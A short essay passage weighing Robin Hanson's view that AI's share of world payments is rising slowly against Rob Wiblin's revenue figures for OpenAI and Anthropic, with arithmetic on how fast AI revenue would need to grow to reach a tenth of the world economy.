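Hanson now prefers a measure that is easier to check than a recalled fraction. He compares what the world pays people, machines, computers and AI for their contributions, and says that AI's share "has long been very low and has been rising very slowly". It is still low. Even Anthropic, which Wiblin calls the most successful AI company, had annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, less than 0.05 percent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

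But it is now rising quickly. According to Wiblin, by mid-2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annual rate of 700 percent for six months and was on course to exceed $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that, if such growth continues, AI could plausibly make up a large part of the economy within ten years, and calls this perhaps the most direct evidence for short timelines. Revenue would have to grow fiftyfold from $200 billion to reach a tenth of today's world economy. That would take less than four years if it tripled every year, and more than twenty if it grew by 20 percent a year.
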